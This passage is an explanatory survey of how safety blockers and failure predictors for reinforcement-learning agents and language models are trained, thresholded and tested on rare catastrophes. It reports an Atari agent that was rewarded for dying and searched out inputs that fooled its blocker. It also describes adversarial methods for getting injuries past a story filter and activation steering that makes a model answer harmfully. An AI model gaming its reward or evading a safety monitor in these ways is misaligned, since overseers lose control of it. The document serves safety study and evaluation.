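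King and Zeng measured the size of both corrections in simulations with one predictor, not on the war data. They reported the largest gap between the probabilities estimated by ordinary logistic regression and by their method, and the change in relative risk from one method to the other. Relative risk here is the risk one standard deviation above the predictor's mean divided by the risk one standard deviation below it, and its true value was about 7.

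| Cases | Share of positives | Largest gap in probability | Change in relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8% | 3 points | 1.28 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 1 point | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 2 points | 0.78 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 1.8 points | 0.54 |

The gap is larger in the last row, with 20,000 cases but only about 30 positives, than with 2,000 cases and 56 positives. Even gaps that look small can matter. King and Zeng note that a rise of 0.001 in the probability of war for each of 300,000 pairs of countries would mean about 300 more wars.

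King and Zeng show that subtracting the second correction would make the estimate less biased, but adding it gives a smaller average squared error. Their preferred probabilities, which add it, are therefore somewhat too high on average. This may suit a gate but would add to the penalty in a fear model.

Penalised likelihood is a simpler way to correct the coefficients, adding a term to the fit that keeps them from becoming extreme. King and Zeng found that its results almost always differed from those of their own correction by less than half a percent. It also works when all the positives score higher than all the negatives, which is quite possible with 10 crashes and makes the slope in ordinary Platt scaling grow without limit. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* suggests a case could be made for always using it, whatever the sample size, since it takes almost no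 extra computing time.

A simple model also needs few safe examples, as the war data show. King and Zeng advise collecting every positive and, where negatives are costly to collect, seldom more than two to five times as many negatives, then correcting the intercept for the sampling. For the wars, that would mean about 5,000 peaceful pairs instead of 302,772. The positives and negatives must come from the same population, though. If the crashes came from city police reports and the safe drives from a motorway test fleet, a classifier could learn to tell cities from motorways.

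More safe driving therefore does little to make up for a shortage of crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reaches a related conclusion using Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity. It calls learning from crashes alone statistically inefficient and argues that crash predictors also need information from simulations or near misses.

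## The Atari blocker: setting a threshold with 120 labelled catastrophes

A blocker can learn from catastrophes that a person prevented at the last moment, whereas crash predictors need real or simulated crashes. Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker this way in their Atari experiments, with only 120 dangerous examples for Pong. They then had to choose a threshold that would stop every later catastrophe.

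### From human blocks to a trained blocker

At each step, the human saw the screen and the action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe action and gave the agent a penalty in place of its reward. A program stored every screen and action, and whether the human had stepped in. The game ran slowly enough for a person to react, and this phase lasted four to four and a half hours.

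The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network on these labels with ordinary cross-entropy. For two of the three games, they also gave dangerous and safe examples equal total weight. The network, which they call the Blocker, then took over from the human, and the game ran at full speed.

Saunders and colleagues set the threshold very low at first, so the blocker stopped many safe actions, and planned to raise it gradually until the agent could learn the game. In a shorter version of the paper from 2018, they add that they chose the threshold using the catastrophes they had gathered, aiming for no false negatives.

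Unlike a cost-based threshold, this procedure doesn't require anyone to assign a number to the harm of a catastrophe. It aims for the most cautious threshold at which the agent can still learn. But it only shows how many false alarms the agent can tolerate, and the false-negative rate remains unknown. It also works best where false alarms do little harm. In an Atari game, a false alarm blocks one move and gives the agent a penalty, which may teach it to avoid something harmless.

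### Three games

Nobody minds if an Atari agent dies, so the researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's move went ahead without firing | No catastrophes |
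| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chose another action | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, the agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and the Road Runner agent died 0.005 times per frame. All three types of catastrophe are "locally avoidable", meaning that someone who sees one coming can still prevent it at the last moment.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because of the forgetting described earlier. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The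 agent with a blocker also forgot, and tried a catastrophic action about once every 100,000 frames, but the blocker stopped it each time. The Pong blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

In Space Invaders, once the human had stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and seldom went under the other two, so the data had few examples from under them. The researchers estimated that collecting examples there would have taken 70 hours of labelling. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen.

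Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying. The player runs from a coyote, and an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker did not recognise this as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for inputs that fool the blocker. The agent then repeated any it found because it was rewarded for dying.

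### Why a few wrong labels matter

After this failure, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, still about 100 deaths per million frames. They compared only one blocker trained before the correction with one trained after it, and agents find exploits partly by chance, so the corrected labels may not account for the whole improvement.

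A few labelling mistakes could matter a lot in the Pong data, because only 120 of the 19,920 frames are dangerous. If a labeller gets 99.5 percent of all frames right, the mistakes would include 99 safe frames labelled dangerous. About 119 dangerous frames would be labelled correctly, so 45 percent of the "dangerous" labels would be wrong. If both classes have equal total weight, each of these wrong labels counts as much as about 90 frames labelled safe.

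Labelling dangerous frames as safe is a less common error but may be a worse one. If the labeller reacts too late to 12 of the dangerous frames, 99.94 percent of all labels are still correct, but the blocker learns that a tenth of the known dangers are safe. If those 12 frames all show the same kind of death, the blocker may learn not to block it.

Wrong labels also affect the threshold. If the developer sets it just below the lowest score of any labelled catastrophe, a single safe frame mislabelled as a catastrophe could lower it so far that the gate blocks nearly everything. Ignoring the lowest few scores could prevent this, but the gate might then miss a real catastrophe.

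At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person can check the 120 positives in under two minutes. Finding dangerous frames among the 19,800 labelled safe takes longer. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the blocker's prediction differed from the label. The second method fails if the network has memorised its labels, since its predictions then match the wrong labels too.

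### The cost of 120 catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

An untrained agent often tries catastrophic actions, which keeps ρ, the number of observations per catastrophe, low. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days. The researchers assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the work would take two weeks.

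Exploration can also make labelling slow. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would have to watch for at least a year.

A developer can reduce N by using a classifier that learns from fewer examples, or labels that also explain why an action was dangerous, and can lower ρ by collecting failures on purpose. The human could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but the program that calls the human back must not miss any new kind of catastrophe, which is as hard as the blocker's own task. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said it would be better to train the blocker beforehand, or to have the AI ask for feedback only when it detects a novel situation.

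### How many held-out catastrophes a claim needs

Suppose a developer tests a finished blocker on n dangerous examples that played no part in training it or choosing its threshold. If the true false-negative rate is α and the examples are independent, the blocker catches all of them with probability (1 − α)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below α, the developer needs enough examples to make this probability at most 5 percent:

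n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

For small α this is about 3/α. The table gives the exact numbers and, for the no-miss column, the time needed to collect the examples at Pong's 0.8 seconds per observation.

| Claimed false-negative rate | Examples needed with no misses | Examples needed with one miss | Watching time, fresh agent (ρ = 166) | Watching time, careful agent (ρ = 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
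| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 2.2 hours | 55 days |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 11 hours | 277 days |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4.6 days | 7.6 years |

If the researchers had held out half of their 120 Pong examples and the blocker had caught all 60, they could have claimed a false-negative rate below 4.9 percent.

At one attempt per 100,000 frames, the later Pong run of about 16 million frames contained about 160 attempted catastrophes. The blocker stopped them all, so its false-negative rate was probably below 1.9 percent. That figure treats the attempts as independent, although many of them probably looked alike.

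Even a false-negative rate of 1 percent would be too high if a catastrophe must never happen. Over 160 attempts, a blocker with that rate has only a 20 percent chance of stopping them all. For a 95 percent chance, its false-negative rate would have to be about 0.03 percent, and showing this would require testing it on about 9,300 held-out catastrophes without a miss.

### Thresholds with guarantees

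These numbers apply to a threshold that the developer has already fixed. Choosing the threshold on the held-out examples introduces another error. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) measured it in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. For each dataset, they set the threshold so that the observed rate of the more serious error was at most 5 percent. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5 percent. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

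Their solution is a form of Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps the rate of the more serious error below a limit and then minimizes the other error rate. They call the class that is worse to misclassify "class 0", which for a blocker is the dangerous class. The procedure has three steps.

1. Set aside half of the dangerous examples and train the classifier on everything else.
2. Score the dangerous examples that were set aside and sort the scores.
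3. Pick the highest threshold at which the chance that the true false-negative rate exceeds the limit α is no more than 5 percent. For a threshold that lets k of the n examples through, this chance is at most the probability of k or fewer misses in n tries when each try is a miss with probability α.

With 100 held-out catastrophes and a limit of 5 percent, this method allows one miss, compared with five under the ordinary method. With 60, as in the Pong example, this method allows no misses, so the threshold is the lowest score of any held-out catastrophe. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 299 held-out catastrophes, so no threshold qualifies with 60.

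The guarantee holds for any classifier that returns a score, though a poorly trained one raises more false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up paper, notes that the guarantee requires a minimum number of held-out examples but no minimum number of training examples.

Even a good classifier can block many safe actions. If the threshold for the "excellent" classifier from the discussion of ROC areas is the lowest score among 59 held-out catastrophes, the gate typically blocks 23 percent of safe actions. It blocks 43 percent with 299 catastrophes and a 1 percent limit on the miss rate, and 69 percent with 2,995 catastrophes and a 0.1 percent limit.

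*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a guarantee that needs fewer positives. It limits the average of any loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious, and missed dangers are a loss of this kind. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states the rule. Translated to a blocker, the developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

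Adding 1 counts the next catastrophe as a miss. With no observed misses, the rule requires 19 held-out catastrophes for a limit of 5 percent, 99 for 1 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent.

The lower numbers guarantee only that the false-negative rate stays below the limit on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of new held-out examples. Any single blocker can exceed the limit. With 19 examples and no misses, there is a 38 percent chance that the true rate is above 5 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for the Neyman-Pearson rule with 59. A company that calibrates a separate blocker for each of a thousand customers might accept a guarantee about the average. A developer who calibrates one blocker once should use the Neyman-Pearson rule.

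### When future catastrophes differ from past ones

Both guarantees assume that the held-out catastrophes resemble future ones. Conformal risk control formally requires exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines to mean that the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case stays the same when they are reordered in any way. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) explains more simply that the calibration data must be a representative sample for the new scan.

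The Road Runner agent violated this condition. The labelled deaths came from its first hours of play, while the later deaths came after 16 million frames of practice, when it was earning points by dying. A blocker could catch all 299 held-out deaths from the early phase and still miss every death in the top right corner.

*CRC-Screen* (2026), which uses conformal risk control to screen DNA orders for hazardous sequences, adds a correction to the guarantee when future cases differ from the calibration cases. It estimates this correction roughly by comparing score distributions. The correction can easily exceed the original limit. If a blocker misses 1 percent of familiar catastrophes, and a tenth of future catastrophes are of a new kind that it always misses, its false-negative rate becomes 10.9 percent. The new kind may also be hard to notice, because its low scores look like those of ordinary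 safe actions.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes, which would also supply new catastrophes for resetting the threshold. But catastrophes are rare by then because the agent is more careful. At one per 100,000 observations, collecting even the 59 examples needed for a 5 percent limit would take 55 days of watching.

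### Blocking on unfamiliar levels

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents avoid familiar dangers in new places. Their first environment was a 5 by 5 grid with one goal and one lava square. Stepping on the lava was a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. An ordinary DQN trained on 1,000 grids still walked into lava on new ones.

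Kenton and colleagues trained their blocker on every state and action stored during the agent's training, labelled by whether a catastrophe had followed. On a new grid, if the blocker flagged the agent's preferred action, the agent tried its next best one, and the episode ended if the blocker flagged them all. The agent with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the ordinary DQN, but when both had trained on more than 100 grids, it solved fewer of the new ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker's false-positive rate was too high.

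They did not test a blocker in their second environment, CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Combining the decisions of five separately trained agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes there, and dropout did not match the ordinary agent. They suspect that CoinRun is harder because its catastrophes are not local. On the grid, the agent dies one step after the mistake, but in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in the air. A blocker would have to flag the jump itself, because one that recognises only the last step before a catastrophe would act too late.

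The five agents were still useful for raising an alarm. Kenton and colleagues tested on 1,000 new levels whether the agents' estimates of future reward could predict a catastrophe, so that the program could call a human. For agents trained on only 10 levels, using the disagreement between the estimates improved predictions of catastrophes one step ahead. It helped less for those further ahead or for agents trained on more levels.

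### Error rates of a 2026 hazard critic

A more recent danger classifier comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded runs. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, trained a network called a hazard critic to estimate the worst violation of a safety rule that will follow an action. The agent generates 16 possible actions, discards those for which the critic predicts a violation, and takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest hazard estimate.

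The paper counts safe cases as positives, so its error rates have the opposite names from those used here. Its "false-positive rate" is the share of dangerous steps that the critic cleared, which here is the false-negative rate. With the names converted, the results are:

| Simulated task | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
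| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| SwimmerVelocity | undefined | 20.3% |
| AntVelocity | undefined | 9.2% |

In the paper, "precision" means the share of cleared steps that were safe, which was 90 to 97 percent on the first three tasks. The share of flagged steps that were dangerous, calculated from the other figures, was only about 26 to 47 percent.

Some of the misses may come from the way steps were labelled. Keswani and colleagues labelled a step dangerous if any violation followed later in the same episode, so clearing a safe action counts as a miss if the agent made a mistake afterwards. They still conclude that the critic wrongly clears a non-negligible share of unsafe actions. Their agent met the safety standard on every task they tested because the benchmark allows some violations, as long as their average cost per episode stays within a limit.

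The false-negative rate is undefined on the last two tasks because the agent committed no violations in 20,000 steps on each, so the critic had no dangerous cases to miss. The other three tasks also provide less evidence than their step counts suggest. The 4,000 steps of DroneRun include roughly 540 dangerous ones, but the standard evaluation covers only 20 episodes per trained agent, and steps from the same episode are far from independent. Anyone applying the 59-example rule to such data should therefore count episodes with a violation rather than dangerous steps.

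## A simulated humanoid and a story filter: finding more failures to learn from

A careful agent may take months to produce the catastrophes a developer needs to train and test a blocker, but the developer can look for failures instead of waiting for them. At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on the mistakes of earlier, clumsier versions of an agent, then used it to choose which situations to test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, paid people to write examples that fooled its classifier, then trained the classifier on them.

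### Learning from clumsier versions of the agent

The DeepMind humanoid is a simulated body that earns reward for keeping its head up. Each episode starts from a random standing pose, and a fall counts as a catastrophe. After almost 300,000 episodes of training, the agent controlling the body fell once in 110,000 episodes. A predictor that learned only from this agent's falls would have needed many more episodes than the agent's entire training.

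Earlier versions of the agent fell more often, and the researchers already had records of those episodes. They took the last 200,000 training episodes, leaving out the early period when the agent fell very frequently, and trained a network with cross-entropy to predict from the starting pose whether an episode would end in a fall. The network also received as input how far the agent's training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its movements to explore. With these two inputs set to match the finished agent, the network estimates that agent's chance of falling from any starting pose.

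The researchers did the same with their simulated car, whose starting situation is the shape of the racetrack.

### Why the ranking carries over

Uesato and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified case in which the chance of failure is a product of two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here x is the starting situation, θ is the version of the agent, g measures how difficult the situation is, and h measures how clumsy the agent is. Suppose an early version falls once in 1,000 episodes and the finished one once in 110,000. Over 110,000 episodes, the early version falls about 110 times and the finished one about once. Since g is the same for both, the predictor can learn which situations are difficult about 110 times faster from the early version.

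It still can't learn h accurately for the finished agent, because that agent hardly ever falls. But an error in h multiplies every score by the same constant, so the order of the situations stays the same. That order is enough for finding failures. The failure-rate estimate below doesn't depend on the constant either, although a penalty like the fear model's would.

Real agents do not fit this formula exactly, since training may fix some weaknesses faster than others. The network receives θ as an input, so it can learn these differences if the data contain enough falls.

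### An estimate that stays unbiased when the predictor is wrong

Let P(x) be how often situation x occurs in normal use and t(x) the agent's true chance of failing there. The failure rate is

R = Σ P(x) × t(x)

Random testing draws situations from P and counts failures. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution, Q, that contains more of the dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

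R = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × t(x)

The developer can therefore test n situations drawn from Q and compute

estimate of R = (1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where Cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the importance weight. If Q makes a situation 100 times more common than it is in normal use, a failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives some probability to every situation where the agent can fail. The predictor only helps to choose Q, so its errors do not bias the result.

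Uesato and colleagues draw a random situation, score it with the predictor f, and test it with probability √f(x). Otherwise they discard it and draw again. This gives

Q(x) = P(x) × √f(x) / Z, and a weight of Z / √f(x)

where Z is the average of √f over all situations. Z is cheap to estimate, because scoring a situation does not require running the agent. If every score is 100 times too low, √f and Z are both 10 times too low and the weight is unchanged.

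The square root comes from minimising the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one evaluation to the next. The average square of one test's contribution is

Z × Σ P(x) × t(x) / √f(x)

Choosing test situations with f equal to t gives the lowest variance of any way of choosing them. A situation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure then gets a hundredth as many tests as an equally common one where failure is certain. Uesato and colleagues note that an exponent above one half may work better if the predictor overestimates danger, and a lower exponent if the predictor underestimates it.

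### When the variance explodes

The ratio t(x) / √f(x) grows without limit as the predictor's score approaches zero for a situation where the agent does fail. Such failures are rare in the tests, but each gets a very large weight. An invented example with two kinds of starting pose shows the effect.

| Pose | Share of poses | Predictor's score | Chance of being tested | Share of tests | Weight of a fall |
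|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.003 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 67% | 1.5 |

Suppose that 1 percent of episodes from unsteady poses end in a fall and that ordinary poses are safe. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Of 15,000 tests, about 5,000 start from unsteady poses, and about 50 of those end in a fall. Each fall counts as 0.003, so the estimate is 0.15 / 15,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct even though the predictor's score for unsteady poses was 25 times too high. In 15,000 random tests, the developer would most likely have seen no falls.

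Now suppose the agent also falls from ordinary poses once in 100,000 episodes, for a reason the predictor never learned. The true rate doubles to 2 in 100,000. Each evaluation includes 10,000 tests that start from ordinary poses, so only about one evaluation in ten will contain such a fall. The other nine will give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. The one with the fall will give about 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true rate. The average over many evaluations is correct, but a developer who runs only one will probably get an estimate that is too low.

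### Search and estimation results

To search for a failure, the researchers scored 10,000 random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the agent fell. For driving, they scored 1,000 tracks at a time. They tested five agents on each task. The first two rows show the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, and the last two show the number needed for a 95 percent chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

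| Goal | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find a crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |

Finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Even including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the search was 61 times faster.

The researchers also tried rerunning the agent from every pose that had caused a fall in training, starting with the most recent. This took a median of 10,000 episodes, and one of the five agents no longer fell from any of these poses. The predictor did much better because it generalised from past falls to new poses.

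The gains are smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a single failure, because an estimate requires testing every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as a sign that the predictor did not badly undersample any important kind. They could check that accuracy only because they worked in simulation, where they ran 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes to get reference values. Running that many episodes with real cars would be impossible.

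They also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen with the predictor's estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so keeping the last version would have been a poor choice.

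A developer could also use the failures the search finds to train or test a blocker. These failures include too many of the kinds the predictor can already predict, so the share a blocker misses is not its false-negative rate in normal use. If the failures came from importance sampling, the developer can estimate that rate by dividing the total weight of the missed failures by the total weight of all the failures.

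### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a Redwood Research classifier that had to recognise injuries in fiction, where no simulator can supply the labels. A language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence, and the classifier had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. Injuries included illness, death and anything else at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Any injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe. If the classifier blocked a sentence, the language model wrote another, up to 100 times.

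The researchers first collected excerpts from an archive of fan fiction. Injuries were uncommon, so they searched for likely ones with rules such as the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. They trained a first classifier on these examples and then attacked it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand that contained an injury but got a low score.
- A language model, GPT-3, paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through.
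- Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Human labellers checked the results of each round.

| Source of training examples | Number | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction, selected for injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
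| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The researchers kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing one fan-fiction example for each attack example they added. About 11 percent of the final classifier's training examples came from attacks. The researchers also repeated examples with injuries up to five times.

Repeating the attack examples a further three to five times had almost no effect. The researchers also designed loss functions that concentrated on scores near the threshold and penalised misses more than false alarms, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like those trained with cross-entropy. The researchers describe these trials as informal, so they are weak evidence that such losses don't help.

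### Thresholds and error rates

Much like the Atari researchers, Ziegler and colleagues made the threshold as strict as they could without making the output worse. Human raters compared filtered with unfiltered continuations, and the researchers used the lowest threshold at which the filtered ones were still about as good. The thresholds were close to 0.002, so the filter blocked sentences with scores as low as 0.2 percent.

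They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new examples that they had not selected for injuries, of which 2,447 contained one.

| Classifier | Threshold | Injuries missed | False-positive rate | Estimated failures per 100,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With handwritten attacks | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
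| With paraphrases as well | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The final classifier's false-negative rate was about 0.08 percent. It blocked a quarter of the harmless sentences, and only about 9 percent of the sentences it blocked contained an injury. These false alarms hardly mattered, because the language model could always write another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their reliability to this tolerance for false alarms and say that other tasks may not allow it.

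The last column estimates how often the whole system would produce an injury. The classifier blocks nearly every continuation of some excerpts, so few accepted sentences in the test data follow them. In use, the language model keeps trying until a sentence passes, so these excerpts matter as much as any other. The researchers therefore weighted each sentence by 1 divided by the share of its excerpt's continuations that the classifier accepts, estimated from 100 samples. If the classifier accepts 1 in 50, the weight is 50.

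These weights cause the same problem as the importance weights in the humanoid's failure rate. The range in brackets is a 95 percent bootstrap interval, found by drawing new datasets from the existing one and measuring how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap can only reuse misses already in the data. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the test may have left out a few high-weight misses, which would make the true failure rate substantially higher. The weights in their data ranged from 1 to 100, and one more miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the final estimate more than tenfold.

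### Why attacks took longer but ordinary misses stayed the same

Training on attacks made the classifier harder to fool. With the rewriting tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a miss in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. But the number of misses on ordinary data stayed at 2 or 3.

With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a large improvement. If training had halved the false-negative rate, the expected number of misses would have dropped from 2 to 1, a drop that could easily happen by chance. To detect the change reliably, the researchers would have needed about 50 misses from the first classifier, and so more than two million labelled examples. Label errors matter too. Two labellers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 examples, and a third person had to decide.

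The misses on ordinary data were also a different kind of mistake from the examples that contractors found by changing words until the score fell. Ziegler and colleagues list four ordinary examples that at least one classifier missed, and call only one clearly injurious. The final classifier caught that one, in which a character mentions someone who has died. The two it missed were a remark that someone had not looked well and a vague reference to a past life. Training on examples like the contractors' can remove weaknesses that ordinary text almost never exposes.

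The longer attack times are evidence that the classifier became more robust, but only against people using these methods. The final classifier also caught more of the attacks that contractors had aimed at earlier classifiers. But the examples that fooled it fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that the training had not removed.

### Failures unlike the collected ones

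Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor is not enough if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of its earlier versions. A skilled agent can fail in situations that a less skilled one never reaches, as the Road Runner agent did when it learned to earn points by dying. The predictor would give such situations low scores, so the search would seldom test them and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low.

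The humanoid predictor has a partial safeguard. It compares a new pose with the 32 most similar ones in its training data and computes

f(x) = (b + similarity to poses that led to a fall) / (2b + similarity to all 32 poses)

where b is a constant learned in training. If the new pose resembles none of them, both similarities are close to zero and the score is about one half, which is far above the usual score. The agent then gets tested on unfamiliar poses. This doesn't help if a new kind of fall starts from a familiar pose from which earlier agents stood safely.

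Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random testing alongside the predictor and using the random-testing result if it includes at least several failures. At worst, this takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone. The added random testing can reveal an unfamiliar kind of failure only if that kind is common enough for it to find.

Redwood's contractors mostly found indirect injuries, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died. The researchers looked for weaknesses in other ways, and after about an hour one of them got an obvious death past the filter, which had a false-negative rate of 0.08 percent. The sentence began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and went on to list military tactics.

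### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a language model will do something harmful once it answers millions of questions. A model can give different answers to the same question, and the question's elicitation probability is the chance that the answer shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be one in a million even if every answer anyone has seen was harmless, so a test without failures can still show how close the model came to failing.

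The method extrapolates from the most dangerous questions in a small test. For each question with elicitation probability p, it computes the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line at the high end:

ln(share above ψ) = a × ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Among n questions, the most dangerous one should be at about the level that a share of 1/n exceeds, which gives

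ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

Since a is negative, ψₙ rises with n, and −ln p for the most dangerous question shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by another third to 6.1 at 10,000 questions, a probability of 0.2 percent, and to 4.1 at 100,000 questions, a probability of 1.7 percent.

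In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that Claude models would reveal specific information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some forecasts were so much further off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test questions.

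The forecast assumes that the test questions and later questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. A line fitted to old questions does not account for new kinds of question, just as the humanoid's training data does not include new kinds of fall.

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. Like the clumsy humanoid, this version fails more often than the one under test. They sample answers from it and multiply each harmful one by its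 probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it answered 74 percent harmfully at least once. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to give similar estimates, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

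The variance can become very large here too, if the original model sometimes gives a harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives. Angell and colleagues therefore generate the first few tokens (words or parts of words) from a mix of the two models' probabilities, and the rest from the original model alone. With an equal mix over the first five tokens, no weight can exceed 2⁵, or 32. Over 100 tokens, the limit would be 2¹⁰⁰, which is too high to help in practice.

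They also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may poorly predict how a model behaves in use. As in Redwood's work, the estimate also depends on the classifier that decides which answers are harmful, and leaves out any harm the classifier misses.

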